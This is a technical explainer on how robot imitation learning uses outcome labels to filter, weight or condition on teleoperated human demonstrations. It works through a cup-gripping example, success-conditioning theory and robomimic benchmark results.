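# Using outcome signals to discard demonstrator mistakes: filtering, advantage weighting and return conditioning of recorded human trajectories

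## Recorded human attempts, outcome labels and imitation

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of people performing it. The people may steer a robot by remote control (teleoperation), play a video game or work through a task on a computer, while software records what the sensors or screen showed at each moment and what the person did next. People make mistakes, and a program trained to reproduce their recorded actions learns the mistakes too. Often the outcome of each attempt is also known. Several methods use this outcome, usually a success label or a score, to tell good actions from bad ones.

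A hypothetical log contains 1,000 teleoperated attempts to place a cup on a shelf. In 700 of them, the operator grips the cup firmly around its body. In the other 300, the operator means to do the same but catches the cup by its edge. The cup ends up on the shelf in 90% of the attempts with a firm grip and 50% of those with an edge grip.

These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but failure rates like these are common. *FOMI* (2026) presents a force-feedback device for recording manipulation. In its tests, three operators teleoperated a robot to pick up a fragile chip, and they succeeded in 65 of 97 attempts with the new device and in 2 of 94 with a virtual-reality controller. The share of failed attempts in a log depends on the equipment as well as the operator.

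### The cup log in symbols

At each step the robot is in a state, s, which covers everything relevant about the situation, including where the cup is and how the arm is bent. The operator chooses an action, a. The robot records only an observation, which can leave out something that matters, such as the cup's weight. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that improve from experience, treats observation and state as the same thing and notes that this is a simplification. The difference matters more with human data than with machine data, because people act on things no camera shows. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that an imitating policy with a memory of earlier steps succeeded 71% of the time on a simulated two-arm handover, against 17% for one without. The cup example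 assumes that all 1,000 attempts reach the moment of gripping in the same state.

A logged trajectory is the sequence of observations and actions from one attempt, with any rewards or final outcome. A reward, r, is a number attached to a step, and the return is the sum of rewards from a given step to the end:

R_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_T

Some authors shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but the cup example does not use one. Its reward is 1 at the end if the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise, so the return from the grip onwards is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

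A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. The behaviour policy, μ(a|s), is the one that produced the log: here, the operators taken together, with μ(firm) = 0.7 and μ(edge) = 0.3. Three further quantities rest on it. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then carrying on as the operators do. The value V(s) is the expected return from s before anyone has picked an action, which makes it the average of Q over the behaviour policy:

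V = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much better an action does than the operators' average in the same state.

| Grip | Attempts | Successes | Q | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 700 | 630 | 0.90 | +0.12 |
| Edge | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| All | 1,000 | 780 | V = 0.78 | 0 on average |

Both Q and A depend on who made the recordings. The 0.90 for a firm grip includes the effect of the operators' later mistakes in lifting and placing. If a clumsier group had caught the edge nine times in ten, V would fall to 0.54. This would raise the firm grip's advantage to +0.36 and the edge grip's to −0.04, even though each grip would hold a cup just as well as before.

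### Behavioural cloning

The plainest way to learn from such a log is behavioural cloning (BC): supervised learning with the observation as input and the demonstrator's action as the answer to predict. Training adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π_θ to minimise the loss

L(θ) = − Σ log π_θ(a|s),

summed over every recorded pair of state and action. A term is large when the policy gives a low probability to what the person did.

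Let p be the cloned policy's probability of a firm grip. The loss for the cup log is −700 log p − 300 log(1 − p). Setting the derivative to zero gives 700/p = 300/(1 − p), so p = 0.7. The clone therefore catches the edge 30% of the time and, if it copies the rest of each attempt perfectly, succeeds 78% of the time, both the same as the operators. A policy with p = 0.9 would put more cups on the shelf (86%), but its loss per attempt is higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.61 (using natural logarithms), because it gives each of the 300 edge grips a probability of only 0.1 and the loss has no term for where the cup ends up.

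*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) shows how demonstrator mistakes enter the behavior cloning (BC) loss. It looks for the θ that brings π_θ closest to the policy the teacher has in mind, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Dropping a constant leaves the BC loss, but with the teacher's intended action a∗ in it. The recorded action is a = a∗ + ε, where ε is the teacher's error, and standard practice uses a in place of a∗.

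One simple repair is to have the robot always take its most probable action. In the cup example, the robot would then always grip firmly, but only because the firm grip has probability 0.7 and the mistaken one 0.3. Sagheb and Losey make the same objection to an earlier method that concentrates the clone on the most common actions in the data, since it fails once most of the data is not expert behaviour. When actions are continuous motor commands and the loss is squared error, the clone outputs the average of the recorded commands. This would send the gripper to a point 30% of the way from the cup's body to its edge, where it may hold the cup worse than either recorded grip would.

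In practice, policies trained by behavior cloning (BC) perform better when their demonstrators are more skilled. Mandlekar and colleagues had six operators of differing skill record the same simulated tasks. On one task, fitting a square nut over a rod, plain BC reached 59% success when trained on 100 demonstrations from the two most experienced operators and 22% when trained on 100 from the two least experienced. Mistakes may not explain the whole gap, because the weaker operators were also slower and people differed in how they did the task.

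### Where outcome labels come from

An expert could watch every recording and mark the errors, but Sagheb and Losey call this slow and subjective. The size of current datasets supports their point, since Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) released about 310,000 teleoperated trajectories in *RoboMIND 2.0*, more than 1,000 hours of robot operation. An outcome label, which is one success mark or score for a whole trajectory, takes far less work.

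A person often supplies the outcome label. In the recordings for *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026), an attempt ends when the task is complete, when there is an explicit indication of failure, or after 30 seconds, and the log is then split into successes and failures. The rules for this split matter because they can give different attempts the same label. That log counts near-failures as failures, whereas *FOMI* counts an attempt as a success even if the operator needed up to two retries, so an operator who fumbles the chip twice gets the same label as one who lifts it at once.

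A program can label attempts wherever it can read the result. In a simulator, it can check whether the cup's coordinates lie on the shelf, and Mandlekar and colleagues gave all their learners a binary reward for completing the task. Video games already compute a score. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) used Atari games, where the score adds up over an episode and so distinguishes good attempts from both mediocre and failed ones.

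Time to completion makes a success mark finer. Amin and colleagues obtain one success label per episode and turn it into rewards as follows:

- −1 for every step before the last
- 0 at the last step if the attempt succeeded
- −C_fail at the last step if it failed, where C_fail is a large constant

An attempt that succeeds 200 steps from now has a return of −200, one that needs 350 steps has −350, and a failure has a much lower return than either, so the label measures speed as well as success. The returns are then rescaled for each task by the length of its longest episode, since folding a shirt and making an espresso take very different times.

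The remaining source is a learned reward model, a network trained to estimate from video how much of a task is complete. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) review existing models in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*. Some take their scores from general vision-language models, which can be unreliable about small changes in the scene. Others learn from targets based on elapsed time, so their scores can rise even when the task has not advanced. Wang and colleagues trained their own model on hand-marked stages and errors. Its average error was about 1% of the full scale on parcel handling, where 1 of 196 test attempts contained a mistake, and about 3% on a bottle-scanning task, where 25 of 120 did. The tasks differ in other ways, but mistakes are a plausible reason for the larger error, which would be a problem for anyone using the model to find mistakes.

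Outcome labels can't help compare attempts if every attempt in the log has the same label. According to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), most robot datasets lean heavily towards successful expert demonstrations, and their makers frequently discard failures or label them only coarsely. One exception is the dataset in *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025), which was built for studying failure and has 4,545 failed trajectories and 657 successful ones, nearly all teleoperated.

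### Mistakes, choices and recoveries

A demonstrator mistake is an action that departs from what the demonstrator was trying to do, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The edge grip is a mistake because the operator was aiming for the body of the cup. If another operator gripped the edge on purpose, because the cup was full of hot tea and its body would scald whoever picked it up next, the action would have the same advantage, −0.28, but would not be a mistake. Moving slowly out of care is not a mistake either, although under the time-based reward above it lowers the return just as dithering would.

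Real logs mix all of this together. The non-expert recordings in *RoboDrop* (2026), a study of how to select robot training data, contain failed grasps alongside unnecessary or inefficient motions. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026) cites earlier findings that novices move more slowly than experts and also make more errors. Knowing who made a recording therefore gives a hint about its quality, though a weak one, because experts slip too. Wang and colleagues had annotators mark empty grasps, drops and other errors frame by frame, and found them in 84 of 2,912 expert episodes. All 84 ended in success, so a success mark does not prove that each action behind it was right. (The dataset contains only successful episodes, which means that 3% is not an estimate of how often experts err.)

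Those episodes could end well because the operator recovered. If the cup slips and the operator sets it upright and grips it again, the second grip is a correct action in a situation that only arises after a mistake. A robot that will sometimes drop cups needs such examples. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) added drops and misses followed by retries to the demonstrations for two grasping tasks, so that the robot would learn to try again. A single recording can therefore contain an action to avoid and, a few seconds later, an action to copy, both under the same outcome label.

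### Filtering, weighting and conditioning

Filtered BC clones only the trajectories whose outcome passes a threshold. Advantage weighting trains on the whole log but weights each action in the cloning loss by an increasing function of its estimated advantage. Return conditioning also trains on the whole log, but gives the policy the achieved return as an extra input, and the user supplies a high return when the robot runs.

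Weighting is the oldest of the three in the literature traced here. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, built on a 1997 framework by Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted simulated robot arms to learn which motor commands produce a desired hand movement. Their method transforms the reward of each trial into a positive number and uses it as that trial's weight in an ordinary regression. This avoided the slow progress of gradient methods and the erratic jumps of random search. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, replaced the raw return with the advantage, which is the return minus a baseline for the state, so that the weight reflects how an action compares with the alternatives in the same state. They report that subtracting the baseline was crucial to the results.

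Two lines of work introduced return conditioning in 2019. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making rewards an input instead of predicting them, with commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) developed a working algorithm from this idea in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019) concurrently proposed much the same idea in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*. They argued that a mediocre trajectory is a good example of how to obtain a mediocre return, so all the data can be useful. Two years later, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to the transformer, the kind of network behind language models, by training it on sequences of returns, states and actions. To test whether their model was merely imitating the best part of its data, they compared it with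 BC trained on only the top-scoring 10%, 25% or 40%, a form of filtered BC that they called percentile behavioural cloning.

Hardly any of this early work used recordings of people. The learners mostly trained on their own trials or on the stored experience of other programs, so their success may not carry over to human recordings. Mandlekar and colleagues tested BCQ, a reinforcement-learning method for fixed logs that belongs to none of the three families. On a machine-generated log of cube lifting, BCQ succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 65% for plain BC. On the nut-and-rod task, with recordings from all six operators, BCQ's success rate was only 14%, compared with 53% for BC.

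Robotics groups nonetheless now apply these ideas to human data. Hou and colleagues use advantage weighting to train the part of their system that moves the robot. Amin and colleagues chose to condition on a label for whether an action's advantage is high enough, because they think weighting discards or plays down too much of the data. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study with 96 robots, runs an adapted version of their method as a baseline. This version gives a positive label to moments above the 70th percentile of estimated advantage and to all moments when a human took over the controls.

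## When an outcome label can reveal a mistake

Knowing how an attempt ended is different from knowing whether the operator made a mistake. The attempts in the cup log fall into four cases:

| | Cup on the shelf | Cup not on the shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Intended action (firm grip) | 630 | 70 |
| Mistake (edge grip) | 150 | 150 |

Treating every failure as a grip mistake and every success as free of one would misjudge 220 of the 1,000 attempts. In 150 of these, the operator caught the edge but the cup still reached the shelf, because the grip happened to hold or the operator recovered. In the other 70, the operator gripped the cup correctly but the attempt failed for another reason, such as a clumsy placement.

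Recordings of surgeons show how common harmless and recovered mistakes can be. In *Analysis of Executional and Procedural Errors in Dry-lab Robotic Surgery Experiments*, Hutchinson, Li and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of eight surgeons practising on a teleoperated surgical robot. They split each trial into short gestures, such as positioning the needle, and found errors in 46% of 750 suturing gestures and 31% of 513 needle-passing gestures. Repeated attempts at the same movement accounted for 255 of the 561 errors, and dropped needles for only 6. A success label for the finished stitch would not show these repeats. Errors and near misses in real operations also often go undocumented because staff correct them before the patient is harmed, according to *Utilizing the Operating Room Black Box to Characterize Intraoperative Delays*.

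Hutchinson and colleagues also counted departures from the standard order of gestures as errors. By this count, self-described experts did worse at suturing than intermediates, with 11 departures in 10 trials compared with 2 in 10. One expert made the same harmless change of order in several trials, which looks more like personal style than a mistake, and a success label would correctly not count it as an error.

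Keeping only the successful attempts discards nothing when every attempt in the log succeeded. Mandlekar and colleagues released 300 recordings per task, and *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) describes all 300 as successful, whatever the operator's skill. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) examined 40 of the recordings for one task, moving a drink can between bins, and found that they ranged from 98 to 1,050 steps.

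### How imitating successes changes the frequency of an action

When a log does contain failures, a success label can help even though it misjudges many single attempts. Filtered BC that keeps only the successes goes by several names, and Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, calls it success conditioning. The resulting policy, written π₊, picks each action as often as the operators did in the attempts that succeeded. Bayes' rule gives its probabilities:

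π₊(a|s) = P(a | s, success)

= P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

= μ(a|s) × Q(s,a) / V(s)

The last line holds because the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so Q and V are success probabilities. Imitating successes therefore multiplies the frequency of each action by Q/V, which makes actions with a positive advantage more common and those with a negative advantage rarer.

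In the cup log, the factor for the edge grip is 0.5/0.78, or 0.64, so its share falls from 30% to 19.2%. Counting gives the same answer, since 150 of the 780 successful attempts have an edge grip. The firm grip rises from 70% to 80.8%. If the robot copies the rest of the task as the operators did it, its expected success is

0.808 × 0.9 + 0.192 × 0.5 = 0.823,

compared with 78% for a clone of the whole log. Always gripping firmly would give 90%, so success conditioning closes a little over a third of the gap.

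The formula removes bad actions more easily than it promotes good ones. A mistake that always leads to failure has Q = 0, so it disappears at once. Q cannot exceed 1, so an action's probability can grow by a factor of at most 1/V. This limit is 1.28 in the cup log and only 1.02 in a log where 98% of attempts succeed.

Repeating the procedure makes the mistake rarer still. The robot practises with its new policy, someone labels the results, and the robot imitates its own successes. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) gives a formula for the policy after any number of rounds. When only one decision matters, as in the cup example, the share of an action after k rounds is proportional to μ(a) × Q(a)^k. The edge grip would fall to 11.7% after two rounds and 2.2% after five. Each round after the first needs fresh attempts by the robot, so anyone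 who has only the human log can run only the first.

### The optimisation problem behind success conditioning

Russo proved that this procedure solves an optimisation problem exactly, although no step is explicitly designed to raise the success rate. The result shows how much improvement to expect.

Suppose that a robot picks its actions differently in one state and then carries on as the operators did. Its chance of success changes by the average advantage of the actions it now picks. Adding up these changes over the states that the operators visited gives an estimate of what a new policy π would gain:

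L(π) = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) A(s,a),

where d(s) is the average number of visits to state s per attempt. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, because a robot that acts differently also ends up in different states. Trust-region methods, a standard family in reinforcement learning, therefore maximise L while limiting how far π may move from the behaviour policy μ. The designer usually chooses the limit.

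Russo's theorem measures the distance between the policies by the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(π‖μ) = Σ_a (π(a|s) − μ(a|s))² / μ(a|s).

The limit comes from the data. It is the action-influence, the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean of the success probability across the actions demonstrators take in a state:

I(s) = Σ_a μ(a|s) × (A(s,a)/V(s))²

Divergence and action-influence are each summed over states, weighted by how often successful attempts visit each state. Among all policies whose total divergence is no greater than the total action-influence, the success-conditioned policy has the highest L.

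To prove this for a single state, let x be the relative change in an action's frequency, π(a)/μ(a) − 1, and let y be its relative advantage, A(a)/V. With E for the average over the operators' actions, the relative gain in success is E[xy], the chi-squared divergence is E[x²] and the action-influence is E[y²]. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E[xy] is at most the square root of E[x²] × E[y²]. Under the constraint, E[x²] is at most E[y²], so the gain cannot exceed E[y²]. A policy reaches this maximum when x = y for every action. Since A(a)/V = Q(a)/V − 1, this means π(a)/μ(a) = Q(a)/V, which is the Bayes formula again.

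When x = y, the three averages are also the same number. In every state, then, the relative improvement, the change in the policy and the action-influence are equal. The cup example confirms this:

- Relative improvement: (0.823 − 0.78) / 0.78 = 0.055
- Policy change: (0.808 − 0.7)² / 0.7 + (0.192 − 0.3)² / 0.3 = 0.055
- Action-influence: (0.7 × 0.12² + 0.3 × 0.28²) / 0.78² = 0.055

The improvement in this identity measures the effect of changing the action in one state and then behaving as the operators did. In a longer task the robot also acts better in later states, so its chance of success from any state rises by at least that state's action-influence. Exact success conditioning can't make the policy worse, but it may not make it much better. Russo shows this with a two-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a player pulls one of two levers and sees the result at once. One lever succeeds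 with probability 0.495 and the other with 0.505, and the player in the log pulls each half the time. The success-conditioned policy pulls the better lever 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better lever would give 0.505, so conditioning achieves 1% of the possible improvement. The action-influence is 0.0001. By Brun and Sun's formula, the policy would need about 230 rounds to reach the point of pulling the better lever 99% of the time.

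This caution comes partly from the chi-squared divergence, which divides by μ and so heavily penalizes moving probability towards actions that the operators rarely took. The identity lets a designer estimate the improvement before running the robot, by cloning the whole log and its successes separately and measuring how much the two policies differ. If they barely differ, filtering by the label corrects little. The guarantee assumes that the policy fits the successful attempts perfectly, which takes unlimited data, so a policy trained on a few hundred recordings can still be worse.

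### Four conditions

The theorem is about success, not about what the demonstrators intended. For an outcome label to pick out mistakes, four conditions have to hold:

- The mistake changes the chance of success.
- Demonstrators sometimes acted otherwise in similar states.
- The recorded state includes what the demonstrators knew.
- The label measures what the designers want.

The first condition fails when operators recover well from their mistakes. Suppose the cup operators learn to retry and rescue 80% of the attempts that would otherwise have failed. Success after a firm grip rises from 90% to 98%, and after an edge grip from 50% to 90%. The operators grip the edge as often as before, but imitating only their successes now lowers the share of edge grips from 30% to just 28.2%, and the action-influence drops from 0.055 to 0.0015. A robot that copies the edge grip but is worse at retrying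 will succeed less often than 90% after it, because that figure depends on the operators' skill. A label that includes completion time might catch some of these mistakes. In the surgical recordings, suturing trials with more errors took longer (a correlation of 0.84), though Hutchinson and colleagues found no significant link for needle passing. The alternative is to label individual steps.

Failures that have nothing to do with the grip do less harm. If half of all the attempts in the original cup log failed later for unrelated reasons, Q would fall to 0.45 for the firm grip and 0.25 for the edge grip, and V to 0.39. The edge grip would still make up 19.2% of the successes. Filtering on the label would discard many correct actions along with the mistakes, but the unrelated failures would remove the same fraction of successes for both grips, so the result would be a smaller training set with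 the same mix of grips.

A mistake that every demonstrator makes breaks the second condition. If all 1,000 attempts use an edge grip and 500 succeed, the edge grip's share is 100% both in the log and among the successes. Q therefore equals V, the action-influence is zero and the policy stays the same. The action-influence would also be zero if every operator had gripped firmly every time, so a zero can't distinguish a universal mistake from flawless technique. More rounds don't help, because Brun and Sun proved that, for a broad class of problems, repeated success conditioning converges to the best policy among the actions the initial policy already takes, so an action that nobody took keeps a probability of zero.

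A single good example changes this in principle, but slowly. If one operator in 1,000 grips firmly, the first round raises the probability of a firm grip from 0.1% to 0.18%, and it takes 12 rounds to pass 50%. These figures assume that Q is known exactly, but in a real log, one attempt is very weak evidence of whether a firm grip is better.

A learning method may not benefit from the outcome label even when the data meet the second condition. Mandlekar and colleagues built a test dataset with one successful and one failed human recording for each starting position of the can, so that success and failure could be compared directly from the same start. Plain behavioural cloning, which ignores the label, succeeded 64% of the time. BCQ, which uses the label, succeeded 45% of the time, and CQL, a similar method, 6%.

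### What the demonstrators knew

Suppose the third condition fails because 300 of the cups were full, the recorded observations don't show this, and the operators gripped every full cup by the edge on purpose. They got half of the full cups onto the shelf, but would have managed only 20% with a firm grip. With empty cups, either grip works 90% of the time. The log has the same counts as before, 630 successes in 700 firm grips and 150 in 300 edge grips, but now contains no mistakes.

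A clone that can't tell full cups from empty ones uses the edge grip 30% of the time on both and succeeds 71.7% of the time overall. Imitating only the successes cuts the edge grip to 19.2% and lowers overall success to 70.7%. This drop does not contradict Russo's guarantee, which requires the state to contain everything that affects both the operators' choices and the outcome. If the log had recorded which cups were full, each kind of cup would have had only one grip, and success conditioning would not have changed either one.

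*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates this kind of missing knowledge from disturbances that the expert doesn't see either. In its example, an airline's pricing experts set profit margins based on seasonal patterns and outside events that are not in the data. The final prices also depend on operating costs that the experts did not know when they set the margins. Someone who sees only the prices generally cannot work out the experts' policy without further assumptions. Shao and colleagues assume that the disturbances are added to the intended action, and that disturbances far enough apart in time are independent. They can then use the earlier part of each trajectory to separate intention from noise and to infer some of what the expert saw. Their method does not use outcomes, and the cup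 example suggests that outcomes alone would not solve the problem.

Pooling several operators can cause the same problem. A skilled operator may both grip firmly and place the cup well, so a simple comparison attributes the effect of the good placing to the grip. Russo notes that when a log comes from a mixture of policies, the state may have to include the full history of the attempt. The earlier movements then give some indication of which operator is in control, and so of how well the rest of the attempt is likely to go.

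### Whose success the label measures

The last condition can fail even when the label is accurate. Success conditioning would treat the deliberate edge grip on the cup of hot tea as a fault, because the label measures only whether cups end up on the shelf. The same problem can arise with any proxy label, or with a score threshold so high that most of the attempts that pass it were lucky.

A less obvious mismatch is that the label records whether a person succeeded, while the designers want the robot to succeed. In *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025) studied logs of demonstrations that all succeeded, though some people used techniques that a robot could not copy reliably. When putting a spoon in a rack, for instance, some picked it up by the edge of its bowl, where it tends to slip out of the robot's grasp.

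Demo-SCORE takes its outcome labels from the robot's own runs. It trains a first policy on all the demonstrations, runs it at several stages of training and records which runs succeed. A small network learns from these records to predict from the robot's state whether a run will succeed. Demo-SCORE scores every human demonstration with this network, drops those whose average predicted success is below a threshold, and trains the final policy on the rest. Fewer than 100 robot runs can be enough. The final policies had success rates 15 to 35 percentage points higher than policies trained on all the demonstrations.

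The demonstrators presumably meant to pick up the spoon as they did, so by the definition used here they made no mistake. Demo-SCORE finds actions that work badly for the robot, whatever the person intended. This may be more useful than finding mistakes if the only goal is for the robot to succeed.

### Logs with more than one goal

*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022), a well-known paper that predates Russo's theorem, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It examines methods that label each recorded action with a later outcome, such as where an object ended up, and then train a policy to learn which actions lead to which outcome. These methods can use every attempt, because an attempt that missed its goal still shows how to reach some other outcome.

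The Bayes formula applies here too, but μ now covers attempts at many different tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues show that training is equivalent to averaging the behaviour from all the tasks, then multiplying each action's frequency by its Q for the desired outcome. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can lower the return by more than the reweighting raises it. In their example, with one state and two tasks, the return is about 13% lower after training than before. Repeating the process can make the policy worse each time, and neither more data nor a larger network solves the problem.

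A variant of the cup task shows how this happens. Operators put cups on a left or a right shelf, each half the time, and can take a left or a right route. The left route gets the cup to the left shelf 60% of the time and to the right shelf 30% of the time, and the right route does the reverse. Operators choose the route that matches their assigned shelf 90% of the time, so they succeed in 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 57% of attempts. Pooling the attempts discards which shelf each operator was assigned and gives each route a share of 50%. Of all the pooled cups that reached the left shelf, two-thirds took the left route, and a policy that copies that split succeeds only 50% of the time.

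Eysenbach and colleagues correct for this by also training a clone of the average behaviour and dividing by it. The resulting ratio is proportional to Q, and they use it to reweight the original behaviour for each task. The correction produced a median gain of only 3% on a standard set of simulated goal-reaching tasks, but 149% when they skewed the data towards poor actions and 62% when they skewed the choice of goals. They suggest that the standard tasks may be accidentally easy because their data are close to uniform. None of the data came from people, who rarely choose actions uniformly.

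With a single goal there is nothing to average, and Eysenbach and colleagues also show that the policy then improves. Russo's theorem gives the size of the improvement and shows how it can be close to zero. "Very suboptimal" can therefore describe two different problems. Imitating past successes can lower performance when there are several goals. With one goal and an accurate label, the policy will be no worse than the demonstrators but can still be far from the best one, as in the two-armed bandit.

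A log of people doing one task, with one success label, belongs to the second kind. If the log covers several tasks and records which one each person was attempting, the problem is easily fixed by comparing successes and failures within each task. Of the attempts that were meant for the left shelf and reached it, 94.7% took the left route. A policy that copies these successful attempts succeeds 58.4% of the time, slightly more often than the operators.

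## Keeping only the successful or high-scoring trajectories

Filtered BC is the simplest way to use an outcome label, because it changes the training data and leaves the learning method alone. The steps are:

1. Give each logged trajectory a score, such as success or failure, total reward or time to completion.
2. Sort the trajectories by score.
3. Choose the fraction to keep, usually written ρ.
4. Train a policy on the trajectories that pass, using ordinary behavioural cloning.
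5. Repeat with other fractions, run each policy and keep the best one.

A plain success label allows only one threshold. The cup log has 780 successes with the same label, so its "top 10%" would be an arbitrary 100 of them. A stricter filter needs a finer score, such as time. Chen and colleagues kept a percentage of timesteps, starting with the highest-return episodes, while Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) counted whole trajectories in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* The choice matters because people's attempts at one task can differ tenfold in length, and a slow attempt takes up much more of a fixed number of timesteps than a quick one.

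The last step requires a lot of testing. Chen and colleagues note that the only way to find the best fraction is to run the resulting policies, so they did not consider the method realistic. The cloning loss is a poor substitute for running the robot. When Mandlekar and colleagues chose the saved version of a policy with the lowest loss on held-out recordings, its success rate was 10% to 100% lower than the best version's. Small differences are also hard to measure. Cloning the whole cup log gives 78% success and cloning only its successes gives 82.3%, a difference that would take nearly 700 runs of each policy to reach two standard errors.

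### Purity and quantity

A stricter threshold removes more mistakes and leaves fewer good examples. Suppose that firm grips in the cup log also tend to lead to faster attempts, so that sorting the successes by time gives these (invented) counts:

| Attempts kept | Firm grips | Edge grips | Share of edge grips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| The 780 successes | 630 | 150 | 19.2% |
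| The 400 fastest successes | 360 | 40 | 10% |
| The 100 fastest successes | 95 | 5 | 5% |

Filtering 400 attempts down to 100 halves the share of mistakes but discards 265 correct grips. The robot must also learn to reach, lift and place from the same 100 attempts, and most of the discarded data was good for those parts of the task.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues analysed this trade-off by deriving an upper limit on how much return a policy loses because its data are finite. The limit grows with the fourth root of 1/(ρN), where N is the number of trajectories in the log and ρ is the fraction that filtered BC keeps. Keeping a tenth of the log therefore raises this factor by 78%. The limit also contains 1/α, where α is the smallest probability, over all states, that an attempt passing through that state beats the threshold. A higher threshold makes α smaller, which raises the limit further.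 This is a worst case, and a real policy may lose much less.

Long tasks make the problem worse. If an operator gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 349 of 1,000 attempts at a 10-step task contain no mistake. With 50 steps, about 5 of 1,000 are flawless, and with 100 steps, about one in 38,000. Every 22 extra steps divide the share by about ten. Brandfonbrener and colleagues make the more general point that matching the best possible policy may require ρ to shrink exponentially with the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. In an example they constructed, the returns that would reveal the right first action occur less than once in 10^(H/2) attempts. For a 20-step task, that is less than once in ten billion, even though nothing in the task is random and the log covers every step a good attempt needs.

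People are not usually this unlucky, since many of their mistakes are minor and they recover from others. Still, filtering whole trajectories can't combine the good first half of one attempt with the good second half of another. Reinforcement-learning methods based on dynamic programming can, because they estimate the value of each state from the states that follow it. BCQ and CQL belong to this family but did badly on human recordings in the tests described earlier, so the theoretical advantage does not always appear in practice.

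Another option is to sample high-return trajectories more often instead of applying a hard threshold. In *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022) object that filtering wastes most of a log in which high returns are rare. They sample each trajectory with a weight that falls exponentially as its return drops further below the best one. In their standard setting, a trajectory at the 90th percentile gets about 37% of the weight of the best trajectory, before a correction for how common each return is. They used the weights to train return-conditioned policies, but the same weights would work for plain behavioral cloning.

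### When hard starts fail more often

The α in that analysis must be above zero in every state. If no attempt from some starting position passes the threshold, the filtered data contain no examples of how to begin there.

Suppose half of the cups in the log start at the front of the table and half at the back, where they are harder to reach. Operators succeed in 480 of 500 attempts from the front and 300 of 500 from the back. Keeping only the successes reduces the share of attempts from the back from 50% to 38.5%. A policy that fitted the data perfectly would be unaffected by this shift, because the Bayes formula for imitating successes holds separately in each state. But a real policy learns from limited data, and filtering leaves it with fewer examples from the back, where it needs more.

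A score based on time does more damage, since it can mistake an easy start for good work. Take a log in which every attempt succeeds, with 250 attempts in each row:

| Start | Grip | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Front | Clean | 100 |
| Front | Fumbled once | 150 |
| Back | Clean | 200 |
| Back | Fumbled once | 250 |

The fastest 500 attempts include every attempt from the front and none from the back. Half of them still contain a fumble, the same share as before filtering, and the robot now has no examples of fetching a cup from the back.

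Ranking attempts within each starting condition fixes this problem. Keeping the fastest half of the front attempts and the fastest half of the back attempts leaves 500 clean grips, split equally between the two positions. In most logs no two starts are identical, so the designer has to group similar ones, or predict each attempt's score from its starting state and rank attempts by how far their scores exceed the prediction. The same applies when a log covers several objects or versions of a task, such as a short form and a long one in recordings of office work.

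Ranking attempts against others from the same starting position requires several attempts per position, which a team can plan for when recording. This ranking can correct only for differences that the log contains, so it won't help if some cups are heavier and nobody wrote down which. If all the attempts from one position failed, even the best is a failure, so that position needs new recordings.

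### Six operators and three levels of skill

The most detailed controlled evidence on human recordings comes from robomimic, a study by Mandlekar and colleagues. Six operators used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms over the internet. Two were experienced ("better"), two were adequate ("okay") and two were inexperienced ("worse"). On most tasks, each operator recorded 50 demonstrations. All 300 succeeded, so a success filter would remove none. But the study also compares training sets from different groups of operators, which shows the effect of discarding the less skilled work.

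The table gives success rates in percent on two of the tasks. Square is the nut-and-rod task, and in Can the arm moves a drink can between bins. "BC with memory" is behavioural cloning with a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier steps.

| Operators | Recordings | Square: BC | Square: BC with memory | Square: BCQ | Can: BC | Can: BC with memory | Can: BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
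| Better | 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 32.0 | 83.3 | 99.3 | 62.0 |
| Okay | 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 6.7 | 72.0 | 95.3 | 58.0 |
| Worse | 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 5.3 | 56.7 | 92.0 | 29.3 |
| Okay and better | 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 22.0 | 90.7 | 100.0 | 68.7 |
| Worse and better | 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 15.3 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 48.0 |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 8.7 | 74.7 | 98.7 | 50.7 |
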